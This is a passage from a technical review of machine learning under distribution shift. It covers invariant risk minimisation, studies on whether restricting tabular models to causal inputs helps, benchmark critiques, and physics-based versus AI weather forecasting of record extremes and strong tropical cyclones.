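The ideal version also has problems. A finite sample never shows exactly the same relation in two environments, so a strict condition may leave only the predictor that always outputs zero. More than one predictor can also be invariant, and the one with the lowest training error may do worse than the others in other environments. Kamath and colleagues proved that two environments generally suffice to identify every invariant predictor if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and the probabilities change analytically (very smoothly) with the environment. Continuity alone is not enough.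 Relying on this result therefore requires grounds for assuming that environments vary in this way.

### Does it beat ordinary training?

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, published the test suite DomainBed in 2020. It includes image collections such as PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A method trains on all but one environment and then classifies images from the one left out. Earlier papers had often tuned a new method more carefully than the ERM they compared it with. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned all methods alike, and none clearly beat ERM. According to Kamath and colleagues, ERM with current networks and data augmentation matched the state of the art.

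A difference between Colored MNIST and PACS may explain this. Colored MNIST has a single misleading feature, which is easier to learn than the real one and is the only thing that changes between environments. In PACS, nearly everything changes between photographs and sketches, including texture, colour and line, so it is unclear whether the training environments expose the misleading features.

The comparison also depends on how researchers choose λ. Nobody has a principled way to choose it without data from the new environment, and Kamath and colleagues note that the choice is often critical to IRM's performance.

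A different colouring scheme can remove IRM's advantage over ERM. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a test on another coloured version of MNIST, using the code released by Arjovsky and colleagues. IRM did no better than ERM, although a classifier given the images in grey worked perfectly. Converting the images to grey requires one piece of domain knowledge, that colour has nothing to do with which digit someone wrote.

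Zhang and colleagues examined whether training was at fault. Most earlier work had trained on all 50,000 Colored MNIST images at once, which can easily leave the optimiser stuck in a poor solution. Using batches of 1,000 raised the average accuracy of seven versions of IRM from 67.0% to 68.4%, and all seven ended up between 67.7% and 68.8%. On this benchmark, batch size therefore mattered about as much as the choice between rival penalties. They also object to using a single test environment. A classifier that had somehow learned the association between colour and label in reverse would score 90% in the usual test environment, although it would be no more invariant than one trained with ERM.

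### When is the stable relation learnable?

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, give two reasons why invariance methods can fail even where a stable relation exists. One is that the environments are too alike. Their statistical analysis covers models of the same form as the lactate example, with k invariant directions among d in total. The number of records that each environment must supply is proportional to

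k(d − k) / (number of environments × γ²),

where γ measures how differently the environments relate the misleading features to the target. If the two hospitals have s = 1 and s = 1.1 instead of 1 and 2, γ is a tenth as large and each hospital needs about a hundred times as many records. If s is the same in both, no amount of data is enough. A few very different hospitals can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

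Zhou and colleagues require the whole distribution of the target given the features to be stable, not just its average. Two hospitals are then enough in the lactate example, because the error of (X₂ − X₁)/2 is 1.5 in one and 0.5 in the other, which rules it out. With many misleading features, their condition for full recovery still requires at least one more environment than there are misleading directions, although fewer may be enough if the shifts have a simple structure.

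The other reason is computational. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search could find the invariant direction from a moderate number of records, but no fast algorithm could. Their proof assumes that a certain kind of search for sparse patterns is hard, which they say does not follow from existing results. The proof also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that hospital data are this difficult. In simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy.

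They also trained on Colored MNIST and two sets of photographs. Waterbirds pairs kinds of bird with misleading backgrounds, and CelebA pairs hair colour with sex. The figures below give each model's percentage accuracy on the group of images where it did worst.

| Dataset | ERM, low diversity | IRM, low diversity | ERM, high diversity | IRM, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54 | 61 | 76 | 84 |
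| CelebA | 76 | 82 | 89 | 90 |
| Waterbirds | 68 | 74 | 84 | 86 |

IRM beat ERM in every case, by 1 to 8 points, but ERM gained 13 to 22 points from better environments, so here the choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. For the two photographic datasets, though, "high diversity" meant that the researchers had removed the misleading association that the training environments shared. This makes the task easier for any method, so it is not a clean test of the theory. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how much the correlation between each learned feature and the label varies across environments before blaming the algorithm for a failure. If it hardly varies, they recommend collecting data from more diverse environments.

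### Choosing the kind of invariance from the data

IRM assumes that the average target, given the features, is the same in every environment. Other causal structures call for other conditions. Under label shift, for example, the distribution of the features given the target is stable, but the distribution of the target given the features is not. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) propose a method that selects among three conditions during training. The distribution that stays the same across environments may be that of the features given the target, the target given the features, or the features alone.

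The method measures how badly the current features violate each condition and gives condition k a weight proportional to exp(−βVₖ), where Vₖ is the violation. With violations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and β = 10, the weights are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Training penalises the violations according to these weights, and β rises during training so that the weight gradually concentrates on one condition. The idea is that features can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, whereas satisfying a wrong one discards useful information.

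On simulated data with a known structure, the method chose correctly in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 samples. On five benchmarks built from published causal graphs, it chose correctly in 75% to 95% of runs. The evidence that this makes predictions more robust is weaker. On Colored MNIST, the method scored 45.2% in the test environment, against 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM. This was the best score among the methods compared, but random guessing would score about 50%. Behnam and Wang attribute IRM's low score to its enforcing the wrong condition. This cannot be the whole explanation, because digit shape satisfies IRM's condition in Colored MNIST, and Zhang and colleagues scored 67% with the same penalty. The settings or the smaller training set of 5,000 images per environment may be responsible.

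On three of the DomainBed datasets, the method beat ERM by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.4 on VLCS (which combines four photo collections) and 3.1 on OfficeHome (pictures of everyday objects in four styles). Behnam and Wang chose the weight of the penalty by accuracy in the test environment, which a user could not do. They also kept the pretrained image network fixed and trained only a small network on top. They trained the whole network only once, testing on PACS photographs, and there their method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. On PACS, a statistical test rejected all three conditions for every choice of training environments, so the method was choosing the least bad of three rejected conditions.

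### Recovering the causal variables themselves

The methods described so far look for features that predict the target stably. Causal representation learning has the more ambitious aim of recovering the hidden causal variables that Schölkopf and colleagues assume underlie an image or a sensor reading. A system that had these variables could answer questions about interventions for any target.

Invariant relations cannot be learned from observation alone. Suppose a robot arm has two joints whose angles, S₁ and S₂, vary independently, each with a normal distribution and variance 1. One sensor records S₁ + S₂ and another records S₁ − S₂. Define T₁ = (S₁ + S₂)/√2 and T₂ = (S₁ − S₂)/√2. These are also independent and normal with variance 1, and the sensor readings are √2 T₁ and √2 T₂. Both descriptions fit every recording equally well, but only S₁ and S₂ are the angles of joints that a motor can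 move. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that, without assumptions about the model and the data, no method can recover independent hidden factors from observations alone.

Interventions can distinguish the two descriptions. Suppose that in a second environment someone moves the first joint more, so that the variance of S₁ rises to 4. S₁ and S₂ are still independent and only S₁ has changed, but the variances of T₁ and T₂ have both risen to 2.5 and the two now have a correlation of 0.6. If the analyst assumes that the hidden variables are independent and that only one of them changed, S₁ and S₂ are the only candidates, apart from their order and scale. The assumption that only one changed is an application of the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. One intervention may not be enough, though. If the arm had a third joint that nobody disturbed, the analyst still could not separate the second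 joint from the third.

This example also assumes that the sensors are linear. Cameras are not linear, and methods for images need further assumptions about how hidden variables turn into pixels. In 2025, Gamella and colleagues tested such methods on an optical experiment whose inputs they controlled, so they knew the true causal variables. None of the methods recovered those variables, and most also failed on a simpler simulated version.

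## Do models restricted to causes do better on real data?

Tables suit the causal approach better than images do, because an expert can often say which of the named columns cause the outcome. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used such tables to test the simplest advice from the causal argument, to train only on the causes of the target. This advice did not help on any of their 16 prediction tasks.

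### Sorting the inputs by hand

The tasks come from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of them belong to TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt released in 2023 to measure how well models for tabular data perform under distribution shift. Each task has one or more training environments and a new environment for testing. The targets include whether a household receives food stamps and whether a patient dies in hospital.

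Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs of every task after consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. They called an input causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and the reverse is hard to argue. A wider group, the arguably causal inputs, also includes those that may affect the target and those where the influence could run both ways. They applied the strict standard in reverse to anti-causal inputs, which are those the target affects.

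In the diabetes task, a model predicts whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the environments are racial groups. Four of the 25 inputs count as causal: sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past. This group leaves out obesity, one of the best-known risk factors. The arguably causal group has 17 inputs, adding obesity, diet and exercise, among others, to those four. Obesity, diet and exercise affect the risk of diabetes, but a diagnosis can also affect them, because people change their habits and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. The six anti-causal inputs are high blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attacks, strokes and current health insurance, which people with diabetes have a strong reason to buy.

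The groups of inputs vary widely in size. In the two tasks about length of stay and death in intensive care, 5 of 7,491 inputs are causal and 1,445 are arguably causal. In the sepsis task, 39 of 40 inputs are arguably causal, so that group is nearly the same as the full set.

Nastl and Hardt then trained about 42,000 models on the different groups of inputs. The models included boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees), neural networks, methods designed for distribution shift, and causal methods such as IRM. For each method, they tried 50 settings and chose among the results by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, without using data from the new environment.

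### More inputs, more accuracy

In all 16 tasks, models with every input had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, to within the 95% confidence intervals. In every task, models with the arguably causal inputs did at least as well as models restricted to the strictly causal ones. In seven tasks, the models restricted to strictly causal inputs predicted the more common answer for almost everybody, so they had learned very little.

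Lower accuracy usually did not come with a smaller shift gap. In seven tasks, the gap was significantly larger for the strict causes than for all inputs. It was smaller only for hospital mortality, where the models predicted the more common outcome for everyone. The arguably causal inputs and the full set had indistinguishable gaps in 15 of the 16 tasks.

Accuracy doesn't distinguish well between models on some of these tasks. In the diabetes task, all the scores lie within about a percentage point of each other, including that of a model that gives everyone the same answer. That model loses accuracy in the new environment only because diabetes is more common there. Nastl and Hardt therefore repeated the analysis with balanced accuracy, and their findings held. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy among people with the outcome and the accuracy among people without it, so a constant answer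 scores 50%.

Five tasks had anti-causal inputs. Models using only these inputs did no better than a constant answer in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. Yet adding these inputs to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. Nastl and Hardt call this astounding, but it can happen when an outcome is rare. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A risk factor that multiplies the odds by 4 raises the probability to 31%, and a symptom that multiplies them by 3 raises it to 25%. A model with only one of these inputs still answers "no" for everybody. If the risk factor and symptom are independent among people with the disease and among people without it, someone with both has odds of 12 to 9, or a probability of 57%, so a model with both inputs answers "yes" for that person.

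Methods that look for causes or invariances in the data did not help either. Neither IRM, risk extrapolation nor three related methods beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal inputs in any of the eight tasks that had the two or more training environments these methods need. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had found much the same for images. Invariant causal prediction, which tests every subset of the inputs, returned any causes in only one of six tasks. PC, an older discovery algorithm, returned some in four of 14. It listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, but Nastl and Hardt regard them as an effect.

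Nastl and Hardt's sorting of the inputs could also contain mistakes. To check, they removed each causal input in turn, added single inputs to the arguably causal group, and drew 500 random subsets of the inputs for every task. Subsets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. All the winning subsets lacked the input that records which skill the question tests, such as rounding. That input is among the clearest causes in the study, so the exception does not favour causal selection. Nastl and Hardt offer no explanation. One possibility, which they did not test, is that schools teach a skill at different times, so students' chances of answering a question on it correctly would differ between schools.

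### Why the theory survives the result

Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theorem that the causal coefficients are the minimax solution, but they argue that tables of this kind rarely meet its conditions, such as a complete set of causal parents. In their own simulations, models restricted to causal inputs were the most accurate in the new environment only after a strong shift.

They add that social scientists would not have expected causal relations to hold everywhere. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that causal regularities often have a narrower scope than people assume.

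Nastl and Hardt also suggest why the full set of inputs does well. If every environment is a reweighted version of every other, with no kind of case missing from any of them, then the best possible classifier for one is the best for all, and a good model trained on all inputs comes close to it. This argument is correct if the weights depend only on the inputs, which is covariate shift, but it can fail if they also depend on the outcome. For example, if 60% of a group have the outcome and those people count half as much in the new environment, the odds fall from 60:40 to 30:40. The share with the outcome is then 43%, and the best prediction for the group changes from "yes" to "no". So their suggestion explains their results only where the relation between inputs and target is fairly stable.

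### The causes that moved

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined how stable that relation was in three tasks with some of the largest differences between causal and full models (income, public health insurance and voting). They used the plots of concept shift that Nastl and Hardt had published for each input. Many of the inputs labelled causal or arguably causal had the largest shifts, including place of birth and race for income, and age and difficulties with memory or eyesight for public insurance. Many inputs outside the causal groups barely shifted.

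Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or unmeasured confounders disturb the relations. Either way, the experiment did not give the models the true mechanism that the theory describes. A third possibility is that the labels are correct and the shifts appear because they were measured for one cause at a time. The theory guarantees a stable relation only given all the causes together. If income rises with both education and age, for example, people with the same education will earn more in a region where they are older, even though the mechanism is the same.

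They also fault Nastl and Hardt for calling inputs causal without checking that they were stable. That check needs at least two training environments, and half the tasks had fewer than two usable ones. Invariant causal prediction runs a similar check, and it usually returned nothing.

Machlanski and colleagues then simulated a case in which the causal model wins. The target is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

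where x is the input they call causal, r is a set of inputs they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. For a simple version, let a be 1, let r be a single input with b = 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent with variance 1. A model with both inputs learns x + r, and its squared error is 1 + (1 − s)². A model with x alone has an error of 1 + s². If s stays at 1, the errors are 1 and 2. If s becomes −1, they are 5 and 2, and the causal model is better. It is also better at any value of s below 0.5, so the relation between r and the target has to lose more than half its strength before dropping r pays.

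The simulation shows that a stable input can beat an unstable one, but its labelling of the inputs is doubtful. Because r appears in the equation that generates y, it is a causal parent of y in the usual sense, and changing s changes the target's own mechanism. A true effect of the target can produce the same reversal, as lactate did in the earlier example. As it stands, though, the simulation gives a reason to prefer stable inputs rather than causes in particular, and in the three real tasks many of the stable inputs were not causes.

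### Hidden confounders and useful bystanders

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) offer a reason the extra inputs help. They suppose that a hidden confounder affects both the inputs and the target, and that its distribution differs between environments. In the food-stamp task, a state's economic policy might influence both household income and who receives food stamps. When the confounder shifts, the distribution of the inputs, the frequency of the outcome and the relation between inputs and outcome can all change at once.

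An invented example shows the effect. Let frailty U be unrecorded. It weakens a patient's defences X and also worsens sepsis Y directly. Frail patients walk slowly as well, and the hospital records their slowness Z, which neither causes sepsis nor results from it:

X := U + N₁
Y := X + U + N₂
Z := U + N₃

In training, U and the noise terms all have mean 0 and variance 1. A new hospital admits patients who are 2 units frailer on average.

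| Inputs | Best prediction in training | Squared error in training | Squared error in the new hospital | Shift gap (increase in error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, a cause | 1.5X | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| X and Z | X + (X + Z)/3 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 0.44 |

The model with the extra input has a lower error in both hospitals and a smaller gap between them, which is the pattern Nastl and Hardt found. Walking speed improves the prediction because it carries information about frailty, and it still does in the new hospital because frailty slows people down there too. If the new hospital measured walking speed differently, the input could make the predictions worse, and nobody could tell from the training data.

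Hidden confounding can also reverse an apparent effect. In one of their simulations, the target rises with the input within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls. IRM, risk extrapolation and a method that minimises the error in the worst training group made the same mistake. The earlier drug example showed the same kind of reversal, with blood-pressure groups instead of environments. A model that is also given the average input in each environment can separate the effect of the input from that of the environment. Reddy and colleagues supplied summary statistics of this kind, and their model recovered the correct direction. Using it in a new hospital requires first collecting some of that hospital's inputs, but not its outcomes.

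Reddy and colleagues present a theorem to support learning such environment-specific relations. It concerns mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. With E for the environment and φ(X) for the features a model extracts, their proof for the case where the inputs cause the target combines two inequalities:

I(φ(X); E | Y) ≥ I(φ(X); E)
I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | φ(X))

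For any variables, the left side of the first inequality minus its right side equals the right side of the second minus its left side. If the first is strict, the second is therefore false. Both can hold only as equalities, so the theorem covers a special case, not hidden confounding in general. The examples above do not depend on the theorem.

Reddy and colleagues' evidence that real tables contain shifting confounders is also weak. On eight TableShift tasks, they estimated how much the inputs, the outcome and the relations between them differ across environments, and found every measure significantly above zero. A change in several mechanisms could produce the same result without any confounder. Seven of the eight estimates of concept shift are also too large to be correct. They lie between about 1.9 and 2.1, but the targets are yes-or-no, so no variable can carry more than one bit of information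 about them. Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to name possible confounders.

The accuracies are more informative. The table gives average percentage accuracy in the new environments, taken from the 2025 preprint. The slides for the paper's 2026 conference presentation give the same figures. Group DRO minimises the worst group's error.

| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
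|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Each figure averages five random settings, which is unfair to methods that depend on careful tuning, such as IRM. Most of the improvement comes from adding the arguably causal inputs to the strict causes. XGBoost gains 6.8 points from this step and only 0.3 more from the remaining inputs, and three of the five methods do slightly worse with all inputs than with the arguably causal group. The results are therefore strong evidence against using only the inputs whose causal role is beyond doubt. They are much weaker evidence for or against dropping the inputs that almost certainly are not causes, since doing so makes little difference.

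### Accuracy on the line

Other critics think that the usual benchmarks could not have shown an advantage for causal methods. Their argument starts from a pattern that *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) documented. When each model's accuracy in the training environment is plotted against its accuracy in a new environment, the points lie close to a line on many datasets, including variants of two standard image collections, satellite pictures and photographs of wildlife. Models that are better in the first environment are better in the second, across architectures, settings and amounts of training data. The relation was weaker for some artificial distortions of images and for tissue slides.

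If models relied on shortcuts that fail elsewhere, we would not expect accuracy in training and accuracy in the new environment to rise together, because leaning harder on a shortcut would raise the first and lower the second. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, infer that benchmarks where the two do rise together do not contain harmful shifts in shortcuts. In that case ordinary training will look robust on them, and a method that removes shortcuts can only throw away useful information. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, give the condition for a useful test, which is that the non-causal correlations must reverse or become much noisier in the new environment.

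Koyejo gives a medical example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). A model learned to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Suppose 80% of X-rays with a collapsed lung show a tube and no other X-rays do. A model that looks only for tubes finds 80% of the cases. Suppose another model examines the lungs and finds 70%. If the test data come from a second hospital where doctors also take most X-rays after inserting a tube, the tube model scores higher again and the benchmark shows accuracy on the line. But the tube model finds no collapsed lungs among patients who haven't been diagnosed yet, because they have no tubes.

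Salaudeen and colleagues checked leading benchmarks and found that most show accuracy on the line. They list the few that don't and recommend building new ones around natural interventions such as a pandemic. According to Stanford HAI, the datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, another collection of datasets with distribution shifts, and included images and online comments. Applying the criticism to Nastl and Hardt's tables is therefore an inference, but a plausible one, because the input sets that did best in the training environments also did best in the new ones.

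This argument risks being circular. If researchers keep only the benchmarks on which models that do better in the training setting do worse elsewhere, they select cases where removing shortcuts is likely to help. These benchmarks fairly test whether a method can resist a harmful shortcut, but they overstate how common such shortcuts are. A hospital deciding which inputs to use needs to know both.

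Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address the second question in a follow-up, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched widely used test sets for groups of examples on which the line disappears, and found groups, sometimes more than half of the test set, where models with higher accuracy in training had lower accuracy. For example, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (MIT IMES) reports that chest X-ray models with better overall results did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. An average over a whole test set can therefore hide harm to some of the people in it, and Nastl and Hardt's comparisons use such averages.

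But a search for examples on which good models fail will tend to find some. For instance, better models will be marked wrong more often on a test example that has the wrong label. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant inputs can be enough to make the correlation negative, even without a shortcut. A negative correlation is therefore a reason to examine a group of patients more closely, but it does not establish that a causal model would work better for them.

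### When is it worth dropping an input?

The replies defend the causal theory better than they defend the advice to train only on known causes. Machlanski and colleagues show that a list of probable causes differs from a stable mechanism, but they do not say how to find the mechanism in a real table. Reddy and colleagues recommend adding inputs that are not causes, which is close to Nastl and Hardt's recommendation. Neither group reports a real table on which the causes alone predicted better. These results do not support the advice as a general rule for tables, and following it lowered XGBoost's score by about seven points.

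Salaudeen and colleagues' argument is compatible with a narrower rule of dropping an input when there is a specific reason to expect its relation to the target to reverse or vanish. Applying this rule takes domain knowledge other than a list of causes, such as knowing that chest tubes are inserted after the diagnosis and that the model will be used on patients who have not had one. Nastl and Hardt themselves mention two tasks where recent research suggests that causal methods could help. One is prediction when hospitals change the information system that records the data, and the other is prediction of death from pneumonia for patients outside hospital.

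The pneumonia case shows that restricting a model to causes may help little. In the hospital records, patients with asthma died of pneumonia less often than others because doctors treated them more intensively. A model that learned this pattern would be dangerous if used to decide which patients could safely stay at home. Restricting the model to causes would not have removed asthma, which is a plausible cause of worse outcomes. Preventing the error requires knowing how the hospital treats patients with asthma.

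Whether to drop a doubtful input also depends on how likely it is to mislead the model. Suppose a model that keeps the input is 7 points more accurate than one that drops it in an ordinary new environment, but 20 points less accurate in an environment where a shortcut reverses. Keeping the input gives higher average accuracy as long as the shortcut reverses in fewer than about 26% of new environments. A user who cares most about the worst environment would drop the input at a much lower percentage. We cannot estimate the actual percentage from benchmarks, because researchers choose datasets that are available or suit their question, not a random sample of the places where people will use a model.

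## Do built-in physical laws and symmetries help outside the training data?

A causal graph shows which variables influence which. A physical equation also shows how strongly, and it should still hold in conditions nobody has recorded. This is why Schölkopf and colleagues rank physical models above causal and statistical ones. Weather forecasting allows an unusually direct comparison between physics-based models and models that learn only from data, because both forecast the same quantities for the same days, and anyone can check the forecasts a few days later.

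### Three ways to build in a law or a symmetry

The simplest way to build a physical law into a model is to penalise the model for breaking it. Let u(t) be how many degrees hotter than the room a cup of coffee is after t minutes. Under Newton's law of cooling, du/dt = −ku. Suppose k is 0.1, the coffee starts 60 degrees above room temperature, and someone takes a reading every minute for ten minutes. A neural network u_θ(t) fitted to these readings alone has nothing to guide its predictions after the tenth minute. A straight line through the first and last readings would put the coffee 54 degrees below room temperature after half an hour, whereas under the law it is still 3 degrees above.

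Physics-informed neural networks, which Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis made popular in 2019, add the law to the training loss:

loss(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (u_θ(tᵢ) − uᵢ)² + λ (1/M) Σⱼ (u_θ′(sⱼ) + k u_θ(sⱼ))²

The first sum runs over the N readings uᵢ. The second runs over M check points sⱼ, where the network's slope should equal −k times its value. Check points need no readings, so an engineer can place them at minute 30 or later. The weight λ sets how much the law counts. If k is unknown, training can estimate it together with θ.

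The penalty pushes the network to satisfy the law only at the check points. Suppose these are a minute apart. A curve that matches the readings for ten minutes, drops to zero before minute 11 and stays there has a loss of exactly zero, because u = 0 also satisfies Newton's law. At minute 11 it is wrong by 20 degrees. Closer check points make such a curve less likely but slow training. There is a literature on extrapolation failures in these networks, including *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023).

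A hybrid model runs the known equations directly and adds a learned correction at every step:

dx/dt = F(x) + N_θ(x)

In the coffee example, F(x) is −kx, and the network N_θ could learn the extra heat the cup loses through evaporation. The known part F enters every prediction, inside and outside the training range, but N_θ is as unreliable outside that range as any other network.

Engineers can build a symmetry into a network's architecture. A network f is equivariant to rotation if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every rotation g. If such a network predicts that a billiard ball will roll 3 metres east, it has to predict 3 metres north when the whole scene is rotated a quarter turn counterclockwise. This is true for any values of the weights, so it applies even to directions that never occurred in training. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples that cover every direction, either in the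 original data or through rotated copies that an engineer adds.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Physics-based weather models solve the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture on a global grid. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading one, and its most detailed single forecast is called HRES. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi are neural networks that take the present state of the atmosphere and predict its state some hours later. Their code contains no equations of motion. They learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physical model, so physics enters through their training data.

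In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared these three networks with HRES on events without local precedent. For each of 244,450 land cells and each calendar month, they found the most extreme values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then tested the models on every later value that beat one of these records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

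Over all days of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three networks had lower wind errors. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had lower errors at almost every lead time, especially for forecasts a few days ahead or less. The networks predicted too few records and made them too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the highest value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 2018 and with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's operational data. They conclude that the networks interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical principles let HRES extrapolate.

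Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison is between different kinds of forecast. The three networks learn by minimising squared error, so each forecast approximates the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES is a single physical simulation with no averaging.

For example, suppose that temperatures depart from normal with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and that a physical simulation gives the true departure plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The forecast with the lowest mean squared error is then 0.8 times the simulated departure, since 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. Over all days, this shrunken forecast has a typical error of 1.8 degrees, against 2.0 for the simulation. On a day that is 12 degrees hotter than normal, its typical error is 2.9 degrees, while the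 simulation's is still 2.0. The shrunken forecast understates every departure by a fifth on average, so its bias grows in proportion to how extreme the day is, much as Zhang and colleagues observed. Yet the two forecasts contain the same information, because multiplying the shrunken forecast by 1.25 gives the simulated departure.

Shrinkage probably does not explain the whole gap. It should be smallest at short lead times, when the outcome is least uncertain, but HRES had its largest advantage at those lead times.

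A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. If 15 of an ensemble's 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 30%. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physical ensemble with two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on land temperatures in 2022. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for record heat was 24% better than the physical ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen.

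The ranking depends on which data the forecasts are scored against. Those results use ECMWF's operational analysis, on which the two Google models had also been trained. When scored against ERA5, the physical ensemble did better on record heat at some lead times. For 2022, ERA5 has 622,799 records and the operational analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues therefore also scored the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, and both AI models again beat the physical ensemble on records, by 7% to 19% at lead times of three to three and a half days.

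A local record is also a weak test of extrapolation. A place can set a record for the month at a temperature that is ordinary a thousand kilometres away or a month later, so the training data of a global network may include many similar days. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out failures beyond the training distribution, but they show that the AI forecasts of record heat in 2022 were no worse than the physical ones.

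### Storms stronger than any in training

A cleaner experiment removes the extreme events from the training data and tests whether the model can still forecast them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, another neural network trained on ERA5, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). "Gray swans" are events that are physically possible but absent from the record. Strong cyclones have low pressure at the centre, so the researchers deleted every training sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly the storms of Categories 3 to 5. As a control, they trained other versions after deleting a random quarter that contained no strong storms. They trained each version five times from different starting weights.

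The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. The versions trained on strong storms forecast the fall in pressure fairly well, although they underestimated it. The versions trained without them barely got below 980 hPa, so a forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than anything in the training data, these versions predicted that it would weaken. They were as accurate as the others on global weather and on weak cyclones, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem.

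The networks had still seen low pressure in training, because storms outside the tropics often fall below 988 hPa and remained in the data. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. Sun and colleagues think this is why the extratropical storms did not help. When they deleted strong storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, however, the network could still forecast intensification in that ocean, using what it had learned from tropical storms elsewhere. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the network trained on everything. Zhang and colleagues report that GraphCast also predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar extremes had occurred in other regions.

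Network forecasts also break physical laws, and one might expect a penalty for doing so to cure the extrapolation failure. Sun and colleagues checked a law that real cyclones obey closely above the lowest layer of air:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the wind around it, g gravity, and f a term for the Earth's rotation. With a wind of 50 metres a second 100 kilometres from the centre, at a latitude of 20 degrees, the surface must rise by about 2.8 metres per kilometre further out. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. But they broke it about equally whether or not the network had trained on strong storms, so the violation does not explain why one version failed and the other did not. Sun and colleagues doubt that enforcing the balance would help,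 because it links wind to pressure at one moment and does not determine how quickly a storm strengthens.

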